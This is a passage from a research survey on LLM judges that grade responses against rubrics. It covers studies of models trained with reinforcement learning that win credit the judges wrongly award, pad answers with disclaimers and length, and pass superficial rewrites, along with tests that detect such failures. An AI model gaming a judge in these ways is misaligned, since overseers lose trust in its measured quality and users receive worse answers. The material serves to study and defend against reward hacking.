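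The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions, using 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that a judge marked as met.

The researchers ran the training in each field twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap to run, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model. They evaluated the results with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in the training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

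Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last check. They then calculated how much of this new credit the panel rejected. For criterion k, let w_k be its weight. Let N_k be 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and let J_k be 1 if all three panel members say the response fails the criterion. The rate of incorrect new credit is

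$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

with the sums running over all criteria for the 300 test prompts. If a response gained credit for three criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points, and the whole panel rejected the first, the rate would be 10/20, or 50%. The measure is cautious in one respect, because a credit that only two of the three panel members reject doesn't count as incorrect.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
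|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, almost two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that all three panel members considered unmet. The weak judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's score for the same model rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth in incorrect credit.

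Part of the increase in the rate is expected once real improvement slows, because the judge's errors then make up a larger share of new credit. The result is still serious, because someone who watched only the training score would have seen steady progress after real improvement had stopped.

The clinical benchmark HealthBench showed a similar pattern with a different judge. Under the weak training judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

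### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four training runs. One language model described why the judge had failed in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples below illustrate these types using our invented company.

| Type of failure | Share | Example of a wrongly credited memo |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the rise in receivables and the reason it matters to a lender. The memo gives only the rise. |
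| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the memo to say that cash flow fell. The memo says customers are paying more slowly, and the judge infers the rest. |
| The judge accepts something related but less precise | 29.4% | The criterion requires a comparison of receivables with revenue. The memo discusses receivables in general. |

Any of these errors can reward generic text. The last type includes cases where the judge checked only that the response was on the right topic, which made up 21.1% of all incorrect credits. Memo A's advice on working capital could earn credit for a criterion about receivables this way. Judges also make this error on text from models that were not trained against them.

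The weak judge produced about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same and changed little during training. The researchers conclude that the errors come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics, not from the blind spots of a particular model. That is plausible, but language models also produced the labels, and related models may describe different failures in similar terms.

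They also propose a way to detect the problem without paying for a panel. At each checkpoint, the model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then measure how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers when it sees only the question. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. Developers could therefore use it to decide when to stop training. But its target is answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

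### When the rubric leaves things out

A better judge removed most of the incorrect credit. To test whether the answers had improved, the researchers had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model on 500 prompts. The panel did this once with the rubric and once without it.

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a winner by majority vote on 432 prompts. On 304 of these (70%), the judges chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

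The rubric-free judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Overall quality fell much less after training with the strong judge than with the weak one, but it still fell. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, the drop in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31.

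Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it might mislead.

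| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

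The largest gains were in safety disclaimers and topic mentions. This would be expected if training favored the criteria that are easiest to meet, since a model can add "consult a healthcare provider" to almost any medical answer without considering the question. Specific facts improved less, but the model still learned to include more of the required content.

Some presence-based criteria therefore test content, unlike a check for headings. Nearly half of the weight was on specific facts, such as the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge can check for a fact like that without a source. But the criterion doesn't penalize errors elsewhere in the response, so a response can earn the point even if the next sentence is false.

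The comparison without rubrics has a bias of its own. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, to mark down responses that listed many items but got several wrong, and to score conciseness. These criteria are reasonable, but they penalize the weaknesses one would expect in a model trained on checklists. A judge with more neutral instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

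The scoring guide for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, so the decline in that score may partly reflect longer answers, which have more room for errors. Among answers to the same prompt during training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). This suggests that the longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims. The distinction may not matter much to a patient who acts on one of those errors.

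HealthBench provides a partial check, because its rubrics give more weight to penalties (22.5%). The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while its overall rating from judges without the rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. That fall is much smaller than the one on the original rubrics, which is consistent with penalties helping, although the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. Gunjal and colleagues reported HealthBench gains from rubric training, but such gains can come with answers that judges rate lower when they don't have the rubric.

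The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that presence-based criteria caused the decline. The researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away, but they name that as a next step, along with adding penalties for specific faults. They also ran each training configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary across random seeds.

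The reference panel also consists of language models, so it may make the same errors as the judges it checks. On a separate set of about 3,200 medical and 3,200 scientific verdicts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human experts (macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally). The strong training judge scored about 80, so on that test the panel was hardly more accurate than the judge it was correcting. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The large difference between the weak and strong judges is therefore more reliable than the exact rates of incorrect credit.

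The tasks also involved answering questions from general knowledge, with no document to analyze. A model trained to critique company accounts could make the same kinds of gains by adding risks, caveats and recommendations that fit any company, but this experiment didn't measure that.

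## Judges that give credit for missing content

Someone who has read the company's accounts can write a criterion that Memo A should fail, such as "states that receivables grew faster than revenue." But Memo A fails only if the judge notices that the statement is missing. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often credit criteria that a response meets only partly or loosely. Judges also sometimes give full credit when the required content is entirely missing.

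### A question the model never asked

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example from medicine. After getting a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, a patient asks how often to attend checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model replies that guidelines differ between regions, but it doesn't ask for the patient's location or say how often to have checkups. The judge still marks the criterion as met.

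Fan and Yoon use the term "vacuous credit" for cases where a judge marks a criterion as met although the response completely omits the information or action the criterion requires. They point to two causes. Sometimes the criterion is loosely worded. For example, a response that only mentions regional differences could arguably meet "considers the patient's location", but not "asks for the patient's location". In other cases the wording is clear, but the judge credits something that isn't in the response.

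They measure vacuous credit as a share of the total credit available. For criterion k, let w_k be its weight. Let m_k be 1 if the judge credits the criterion, and let e_k be 1 if the response omits the required content entirely. With P as the total credit available, the vacuous part of the score is

$$V = \frac{1}{P}\sum_k w_k\, m_k\, e_k$$

Under the three-criterion rubric at the start of this report, a memo scored 5 out of 10 because it didn't explain whether sales growth had turned into cash. Suppose the memo had said that cash flow matters for growing companies, and the judge had accepted that as the explanation. Its score would have doubled to 10, with half the points given for an explanation the memo didn't contain.

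Fan and Yoon trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The judge's scores rose during training, while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. A stronger model that audited the responses found vacuous credit throughout.

### The deletion test

To test whether credit depends on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. One edit deleted everything that met a particular criterion and kept the generic statements. The control edit deleted generic statements and kept the required content. The two training judges then graded the original and both edited versions.

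| Judge | Awards kept after deleting the required content | Awards kept after deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A reliable judge would have kept almost no awards when the required content was removed (first column) and almost all of them when only generic text was removed (second column). The second column serves as a control because any edit can change a verdict. Out of every 100 awards, GPT-4o-mini withdrew 18 when the required content was removed and about 7 when only generic text was removed, a difference of only about 11. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was about 25.

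These rates cover only cases where the judge had already given credit. Some of the original responses may have lacked the required content from the start, leaving nothing to delete and no reason for the credit to change. The test measures how often a judge's credit depends on the right content, but it may overstate how often the same judge would miss an omission in a new response. GPT-5.5 may also have left traces of the required content in some of its edits, which would partly justify keeping the credit.

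Both judges are small, inexpensive models, and all the prompts were medical. The newer judge did better, and Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge made far fewer incorrect awards than their weak one. A leading model would therefore probably keep fewer awards than these two did. Small judges are still a realistic choice for training, where cost matters. The test would be easy to repeat on critiques of documents. For Memo D, it would mean deleting the comparison of receivables with revenue, leaving the headings and general remarks, and checking whether the judge withdraws the points.

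### How one false award reverses a training signal

Vacuous credit does more damage in training than its share of the score suggests, because many training methods use relative scores. Fan and Yoon use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses and training compares each one with the rest of the group. If response j has reward R_j, and the group has mean reward R̄ and standard deviation s, the response's advantage is

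$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{s}$$

The full formula adds a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four responses answer the stent patient, and asking for the patient's location is worth 0.4 of the reward. Responses 1 to 3 ask for it. Response 4 only says that guidelines vary, but the judge still credits it with asking.

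| Response | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward with the false award | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.71 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.71 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.7 | +1.22 |

With correct grading, training would discourage the fourth response and encourage the first two. With the false award, training encourages only the fourth. The award also harms the third response, which did ask for the location, even though that response's own reward hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but Fan and Yoon found that correcting a single award could reverse the sign of an advantage in groups recorded during their training runs.

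### Scoring presence, correctness and support separately

Fan and Yoon's remedy, also called MetaRubric, replaces the single verdict on each criterion with three scores between 0 and 1. Coverage measures whether the required information or action is present. Satisfaction measures whether the response fulfills the requirement correctly. Support measures whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. For a task based on a document, that evidence is the document. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three.

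If a criterion requires the growth rate of receivables, Memo D should score 1 on all three. Memo C states a rate, so it earns credit for coverage, but 8% is wrong and the accounts don't support it. Memo A gives no rate and should score 0 for coverage. It would still earn nothing on this criterion even if a generous judge accepted its advice on working capital as satisfying it.

One model gives all three scores in response to one prompt, so a judge that overlooks an omission when scoring satisfaction may overlook it again when scoring coverage. MetaRubric therefore adds a check that doesn't depend on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers multiple-choice questions about the facts of the case using only the response. In our example, a question might offer four growth rates for receivables. The small model could find the correct answer, 80%, in Memo D but would have to guess if given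 Memo A. For training, the researchers kept only questions that the small model got wrong without the response, so that a correct answer was more likely to come from reading it.

The method also changes the rubric during training. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing and rewrites unclear criteria. It accepts a rewrite only if the new wording brings the judge's verdicts on held-out responses closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. It also pairs every prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, to reward attention to the details of each case.

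The best evidence that all this helps comes from PubMedQA, because its answers don't need a judge. Each of its 500 test questions asks for a yes, no or maybe answer based on the abstract of a medical paper. Fan and Yoon compared their method with ordinary GRPO and three variants of it:

| Model | GRPO | Best of the three variants | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
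| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric beat GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, but its lead over the best variant was much smaller, and for Qwen3-8B it was only one question out of 500. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, MetaRubric beat GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points, although one variant did slightly better than MetaRubric with Qwen3-4B. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

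Removing the coverage and support checks lowered Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.2 points. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2, so revising the rubric seems to have mattered more than the checks. Across the three open-ended benchmarks, the small reader's accuracy was also 3.2 to 5.7 points higher when it used answers from models trained with MetaRubric rather than GRPO. But on HealthBench-Hard it was right only 35% to 37% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The trained models' answers still left out many of the facts the questions covered, or stated them too unclearly for a small reader to use. These results describe the trained models and don't show how many awards the new judge would keep in a deletion test.

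### Changing only the presentation

A judge can also favor a text for qualities that have nothing to do with its content. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, tested for this by rewriting research reports without changing their arguments. They sampled 300 reports and had Gemini 2.5 Pro alter them, using five kinds of superficial change:

| Change | What the rewrite does |
|---|---|
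| Length | Repeats points in different words |
| Structure | Adds light headings, numbering and signposts |
| Evidence labels | Lists existing statements as "evidence" |
| Causal wording | Puts existing reasoning into "because" and "therefore" form |
| Hedging | Adds cautious phrases and generic limitations |

Two trained annotators checked that the rewrites added no new claims or evidence. Seven judges then compared each rewrite with its original, using a rubric written for that pair of texts. An attack succeeded if the judge preferred the rewrite. A tie counted as resistance, since the two texts made the same argument.

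Adding length was the most consistently effective change. Structure and evidence labels had some effect, and hedging had the least. The paper charts the success rates without listing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of each effect. The rates also need a baseline, because a judge that seldom declares a tie could prefer the rewrite in nearly half of the pairs by chance. Still, people also make the mistake of favoring longer text, as the padded peer reviews at NeurIPS showed, and the judges made it even with a detailed rubric.

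Zhao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which the rewrite damaged one aspect of the report's logic, for example by removing the step that linked a cause to its effect. DeepSeek-V3 missed the most defects. OpenAI's o3, a model designed for reasoning, was comparatively weak at noticing missing links between evidence and conclusions. The researchers suggest that it fills in the missing step and then grades the argument as if the report had included it. That would match the second most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, where judges treated something unstated as stated. If so, judges that reason better may still give vacuous credit, because they are also better at filling gaps.

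Agreement rose as rubrics became more specific, both among human annotators and between automated judges and human experts. Three annotators comparing reports agreed 70% of the time on average without a rubric, 79% with general definitions of each aspect of logic, and 82% with criteria written for the particular reports.

### The size of format bias

Rewriting experiments show that presentation can change a judge's verdict, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead collected judges' mistakes and looked for their causes. Their benchmark has 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question. Rubric scores ranked the reports in each set, and annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them checked the rankings. GPT-4.1 chose the better report in 92% of the pairs, while most other large models did so in 75%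 to 88%.

The researchers examined 52 wrong judgments by three models and assigned each a main cause. They then had a language model classify all the wrong judgments by those models in the same way.

| Main cause | Manual analysis | Automatic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by standards other than the rubric's | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Lacked the relevant knowledge | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Overlooked missing or invented citations | 7.7% | 8.8% |
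| Favored structure or length | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| Other, mostly judgments with no reasoning | 13.5% | 12.1% |

By manual count, format bias caused about one error in 13, but this may understate the problem. The figure rests on just four of 52 judgments, all from 20 difficult cases that the researchers picked by hand. More importantly, the benchmark was meant to include only reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, excluding web addresses. That leaves little opportunity for length bias, which was the most effective bias in *ReportLogic*.

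The largest category also contains errors that depend on surface features. In one case, the question was whether small language models learn more from reinforcement learning or from imitating larger models. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why imitation works better, which only one report did. All three judges preferred the other report, citing its recent references and concrete test results. These are surface signs of quality, as headings are, but the researchers counted the case as a departure from the rubric. The judges also seem to have compared the reports without seeing the rubric. If so, the 63.5% shows that the judges' own standards differ from the rubric writer's, not that they ignore instructions.

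Format bias also varied with the judge and the material. About 80% of the structure and length errors came from DeepSeek-V3. In one case, it preferred a report with diagrams, code and a performance figure from a single blog over a shorter one that cited the official specification. Structure and length errors, together with the related error of confusing breadth with coverage, made up around 19% of mistakes on the Chinese-language reports and under 2% on the English-language scientific ones.

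The two papers are therefore compatible. Presentation is the only thing that can mislead a judge when two texts differ in nothing else, but most errors have other causes when the texts differ in many ways and have similar lengths. No single percentage describes format bias in general, and removing format bias entirely would still leave most of the errors Liu and colleagues found. The citation errors are just as worrying for grounding. In one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references because of its specific details, such as a "60.82% power reduction", even though it noted that the citations might not be real.

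### Agreement between judges

Benchmark developers often check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of other judges. Agreement shows that the verdicts aren't random, but judges can agree for bad reasons. Three judges that only counted headings would agree perfectly on our four memos without using the accounts.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) measured how closely LLM judges agree, using 105,600 gradings. Three leading models of the time (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded responses by 32 language models to 100 writing tasks, with the randomness of the judges' output set to 11 different levels. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72. This difference matters most for training, which relies on the scores for individual responses.

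One task was to write an investor pitch for an education company in China. The response projected rapid growth in paid after-school tutoring. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. None of them mentioned that a 2021 government policy had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind. The researchers then made each judge write down relevant knowledge, consider its likely biases and draw up a rubric before grading. Claude's score fell to 6.5, and it cited both the policy and projections that contradicted each other. GPT gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9.

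Across all the tasks, this procedure reduced agreement between the judges by 34% for responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-235B, the two models used in this part of the study. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from shared reactions to fluency, tone and formatting. In a further test, judges that each wrote their own rubric agreed very little, with an average correlation of about 0.24. When the judges wrote their own criteria under the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlation rose to about 0.62. The researchers calculate that shared structure accounts for 62% of the agreement.

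A fall in agreement doesn't prove that the new scores are better. Judges with different rubrics measure different things, so they would disagree more even if all of them had been careful from the start. The study has no human grades to check the scores against, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that the change isn't just noise, since agreement rose for educational and academic writing, where professional standards are clearer. But the largest fall they report for any type of writing is 0.06, which is hard to reconcile with an overall fall of 0.14 to 0.22. The pitch is better evidence than the averages because anyone can verify the ban.

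*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on 2,430 pairs of answers about community health. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with each other was 0.445, but their agreement with people was only 0.128. Measuring only the agreement among judges would have made them seem far more reliable than they were.

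Panel members in the studies by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Fan and Yoon may share errors in the same way, even when they vote unanimously. The deletion test is less exposed to this problem because it compares a judge's verdicts on two versions of the same text. Someone must confirm that the content is gone, but this is usually easier than deciding whether a whole response is good.

### Giving the judge a correct answer

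Some judges fail because they don't know enough. In one case that Liu and colleagues examined, two reports gave the box-office takings of the Chinese film *Ne Zha 2* as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, so the reports correctly put the takings at about $2.1 billion. Two judges read *yi* as billion, arrived at a figure ten times too high and called it a fabrication. They then marked down only one of the two reports for it.

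*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that shares some authors with *FrontierFinance*, measured how much a judge's own knowledge affects its grading. It used 160 questions written and answered by finance professionals, and 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. One finance question gives the payments on a two-year telephone lease and asks how the lease affects the year's financial statements. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Language models then graded the same responses using no reference answer, their own answer, or an expert's answer.

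The results for GPT-4o, again measured by kappa, show the pattern:

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o was poor at judging responses to questions it couldn't answer itself. Its own answer didn't help because it was wrong. With the expert's answer, its agreement with the annotators rose to 0.81. All five judge models improved when given expert answers, and a small model with them could grade better than GPT-4o without them.

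A model can write the reference answer, but the answer has to be correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with the annotators was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with human-checked GPT-4o answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references containing deliberate errors. Checking matters in practice, since 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers in the existing benchmark were wrong or reached the right result through faulty reasoning.

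The judges in this study are now old, and newer ones can answer many more questions. But the problem occurs when a question is beyond the judge's ability, and people will keep using judges to grade work on hard questions. The study also used questions with one right answer. For a critique, the nearest equivalent to a right answer is a checked list of relevant facts from the source, such as the 80% rise in receivables.

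Such a list would help a judge that lacks the facts, but it may not help one that fails to check whether the critique contains them. Krumdick and colleagues looked at why judges had accepted responses that contradicted a deliberately wrong reference. A few judges had identified the error in the reference and rightly overruled it, but most had made reasoning mistakes, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed when they didn't.

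## Testing whether a critique depends on its source

The deletion test changes a critique and checks whether the judge detects the change. Researchers can also keep the critique the same and replace its source. A measure of grounding should score Memo D lower when researchers pair it with another company's accounts, while the score of the generic Memo A should stay the same.

### The shuffle test

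A shuffle test pairs critiques with the wrong sources and measures how far their score falls. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, used one to find out whether GPT-4, a leading model at the time, wrote generic feedback. They collected 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 3,096 papers from 15 journals of the *Nature* family, along with the human reviews of each paper. The procedure had five steps:

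1. GPT-4 received the opening part of each paper, which covered most or all of a typical ICLR paper and about half of a typical *Nature* one, and wrote feedback on it.
2. GPT-4 then turned each piece of feedback, its own and the human reviewers', into a list of separate criticisms.
3. It compared its list with each reviewer's list, picked out criticisms that made the same point, and rated how similar they were. The researchers kept only matches with a rating of at least 7 out of 10.
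4. They calculated the hit rate, which is the share of GPT-4's criticisms that matched one from the reviewer. If GPT-4 made ten criticisms and the reviewer had made four of them too, the hit rate was 40%.
5. They paired GPT-4's feedback with human reviews of a different paper and repeated the comparison. For ICLR, the other paper came from the same year. For *Nature*, it came from the same journal and the same broad category, such as biological sciences.

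| | GPT-4 and a reviewer of the same paper | GPT-4 and a reviewer of a different paper | Two human reviewers of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 35.25% |
| *Nature* journals | 30.85% | 0.43% | 28.58% |

GPT-4's matching was fairly reliable. When people checked about 12,000 pairs of comments, 78% of the matches it had found were real, and it had found 88% of all the real matches.

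These results show that GPT-4's feedback was not wholly generic. If it had written the same comments for every paper, shuffling would have left the average hit rate unchanged. After shuffling, about a tenth of the overlap remained for ICLR papers and just over 1% for papers in the *Nature* journals. The ICLR share was probably higher because ICLR papers all come from one field, where requests such as "test on more datasets" fit many papers.

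The shuffle test shows less about how closely the comments engaged with each paper, because a comment can pass by fitting the paper's topic without citing any result. Suppose GPT-4 and a human reviewer both say that a speech translation paper needs tests on languages other than English. GPT-4's comment matches the human review and would not match a review of a paper on protein structure, but anyone could have written it after reading the title. Shuffling reviews among papers on the same narrow topic would be a harder test, because only comments about a paper's details would lose their matches.

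The test can also miss vague comments, because the drop in hit rate reflects only the comments that matched in the first place. Suppose feedback contains ten comments, of which four match a reviewer's and six are too vague to match anything. Its hit rate would be 40% with the right paper and close to zero with the wrong one, much like the ICLR result, even though most of the feedback was generic.

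A survey by Liang and colleagues suggests that this happened to some extent. They asked 308 researchers about GPT-4's feedback on their own papers, and about 31% considered it at least as specific as typical peer reviews. One participant called the reasons it gave "too vague and not domain specific."

### Similar reviews of different papers

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence on newer models. They used agents running on GPT-5.1 and Claude to review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and wording, and scored the similarity between reviews of different papers, with higher scores for more similar reviews.

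| Reviewer | Similarity between reviews of different papers | Most common stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.470 | In under 1% of papers |
| Claude | 0.553 | "How does the method handle", in 21.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.646 | "If not, can you comment on", in 13.3% |

The difference remained when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate in the summaries doesn't fully explain it. But a single model wrote all the reviews in each AI group, while many different people wrote the human ones, and any single writer repeats favorite phrases. Among the 75,800 actual ICLR 2026 reviews, the gap was much smaller (0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for all others). The models seem to write more uniformly than people do, but a question that begins "How does the method handle" can still end with something specific to the paper, so these figures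 don't measure how many of the models' comments would fit another paper.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, turned the shuffle test into a score. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads two texts and decides whether they concern the same source. Some pairs really do, and others come from shuffling. The score is

$$\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

where TPR is the share of real pairs the model recognizes and TNR is the share of shuffled pairs it rejects. A model that recognizes 90% of the real pairs and rejects 80% of the shuffled ones gives a score of 0.7. If the texts are so generic that the model can only guess, the score is 0.

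This worked well for summaries and translations but poorly for peer reviews. Robertson and Koyejo had a model write reviews of 100 ICLR papers under various instructions, some of which told it to make little effort or to distort the paper. They compared the resulting scores with those of an ordinary judge that saw the reviews but not the paper:

| Type of review | Same-source score | Judge without the paper |
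|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Low effort | 0.894 | 0.777 |
| Distorts the results | 0.893 | 0.750 |
| Distorts the method | 0.758 | 0.913 |
| Actual human review | 0.818 | 0.383 |

The judge without the paper gave its highest score to reviews that misrepresented the method. The same-source score caught those reviews, but it barely distinguished faithful reviews from lazy ones or from ones with distorted results. A shuffle test would be expected to have this weakness, since even a lazy review makes clear which paper it is about. Robertson and Koyejo also acknowledge that a writer could raise the score by packing in details from the source, useful or not. Memo B would score well because it copies figures from the accounts.

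### Predicting another reviewer's critique

Matching comments requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) replaces these decisions with probabilities. Its metric, GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information), measures how much a critique helps a language model predict what another reviewer of the same source wrote.

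Let x be the critique being graded and y the other reviewer's critique, called the reference. (In the earlier formula for source-blind grades, x stood for the source.) The pointwise mutual information between them is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x; y) = \log \Pr(y \mid x) - \log \Pr(y)$$

The first term measures how likely the reference is when the critique is in the model's prompt, and the second measures how likely it is without the critique. A language model can be used to calculate both because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the reference to get the probability of the whole text.

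Suppose another analyst has read our company's accounts and written, "Customers are paying more slowly, so the extra sales brought in little cash." With no memo in the prompt, the model gives this sentence a probability of one in a million. All the numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Memo in the prompt | Probability of the analyst's sentence | Increase | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
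| None | 0.000001 | | |
| Memo A | 0.000002 | 2 times | log 2 = 0.69 |
| Memo D | 0.001 | 1,000 times | log 1,000 = 6.91 |

Memo A helps predict the critique a little, because advice about working capital makes a remark about cash slightly more likely. Memo D helps far more, because it reports the same problem. Averaged over many sources, these values estimate the mutual information between one reviewer's critiques and another's, which is zero if knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

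If two reviews share a style, one also helps to predict the other's wording, whether or not their judgments agree. GEM therefore first has GPT-4o rewrite both reviews in a standard form.

Topic is a harder problem. Any review of a paper on speech translation makes the words "speech" and "translation" more likely in the next one. A variant called GEM-S deals with this by giving the model a synopsis z, usually the paper's abstract, in both terms:

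$$\mathrm{PMI}(x; y \mid z) = \log \Pr(y \mid x, z) - \log \Pr(y \mid z)$$

The score now counts only what the critique adds to the abstract. In the company example, the synopsis could be that revenue rose 15% and management calls the growth cash-generative. Suppose the synopsis alone raises the probability of the analyst's sentence to 0.00001. If adding Memo A leaves that probability unchanged, the memo's score falls from 0.69 to 0. If adding Memo D raises it to 0.001, that memo still scores log 100, or 4.61.

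### Damaged and padded reviews

Xu and colleagues tested GEM on 300 papers from ICLR 2023. For each paper, they used one human review as the critique and two others as references. They then altered the critiques, either by removing information, which should lower the score, or by changing only the wording or adding filler, which shouldn't raise it. The table shows the average change in score, in standard deviations, for GEM, GEM-S and a GPT-4o judge that graded the reviews on criteria such as coverage and how well they supported their points.

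| Alteration | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete every other sentence and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace the review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
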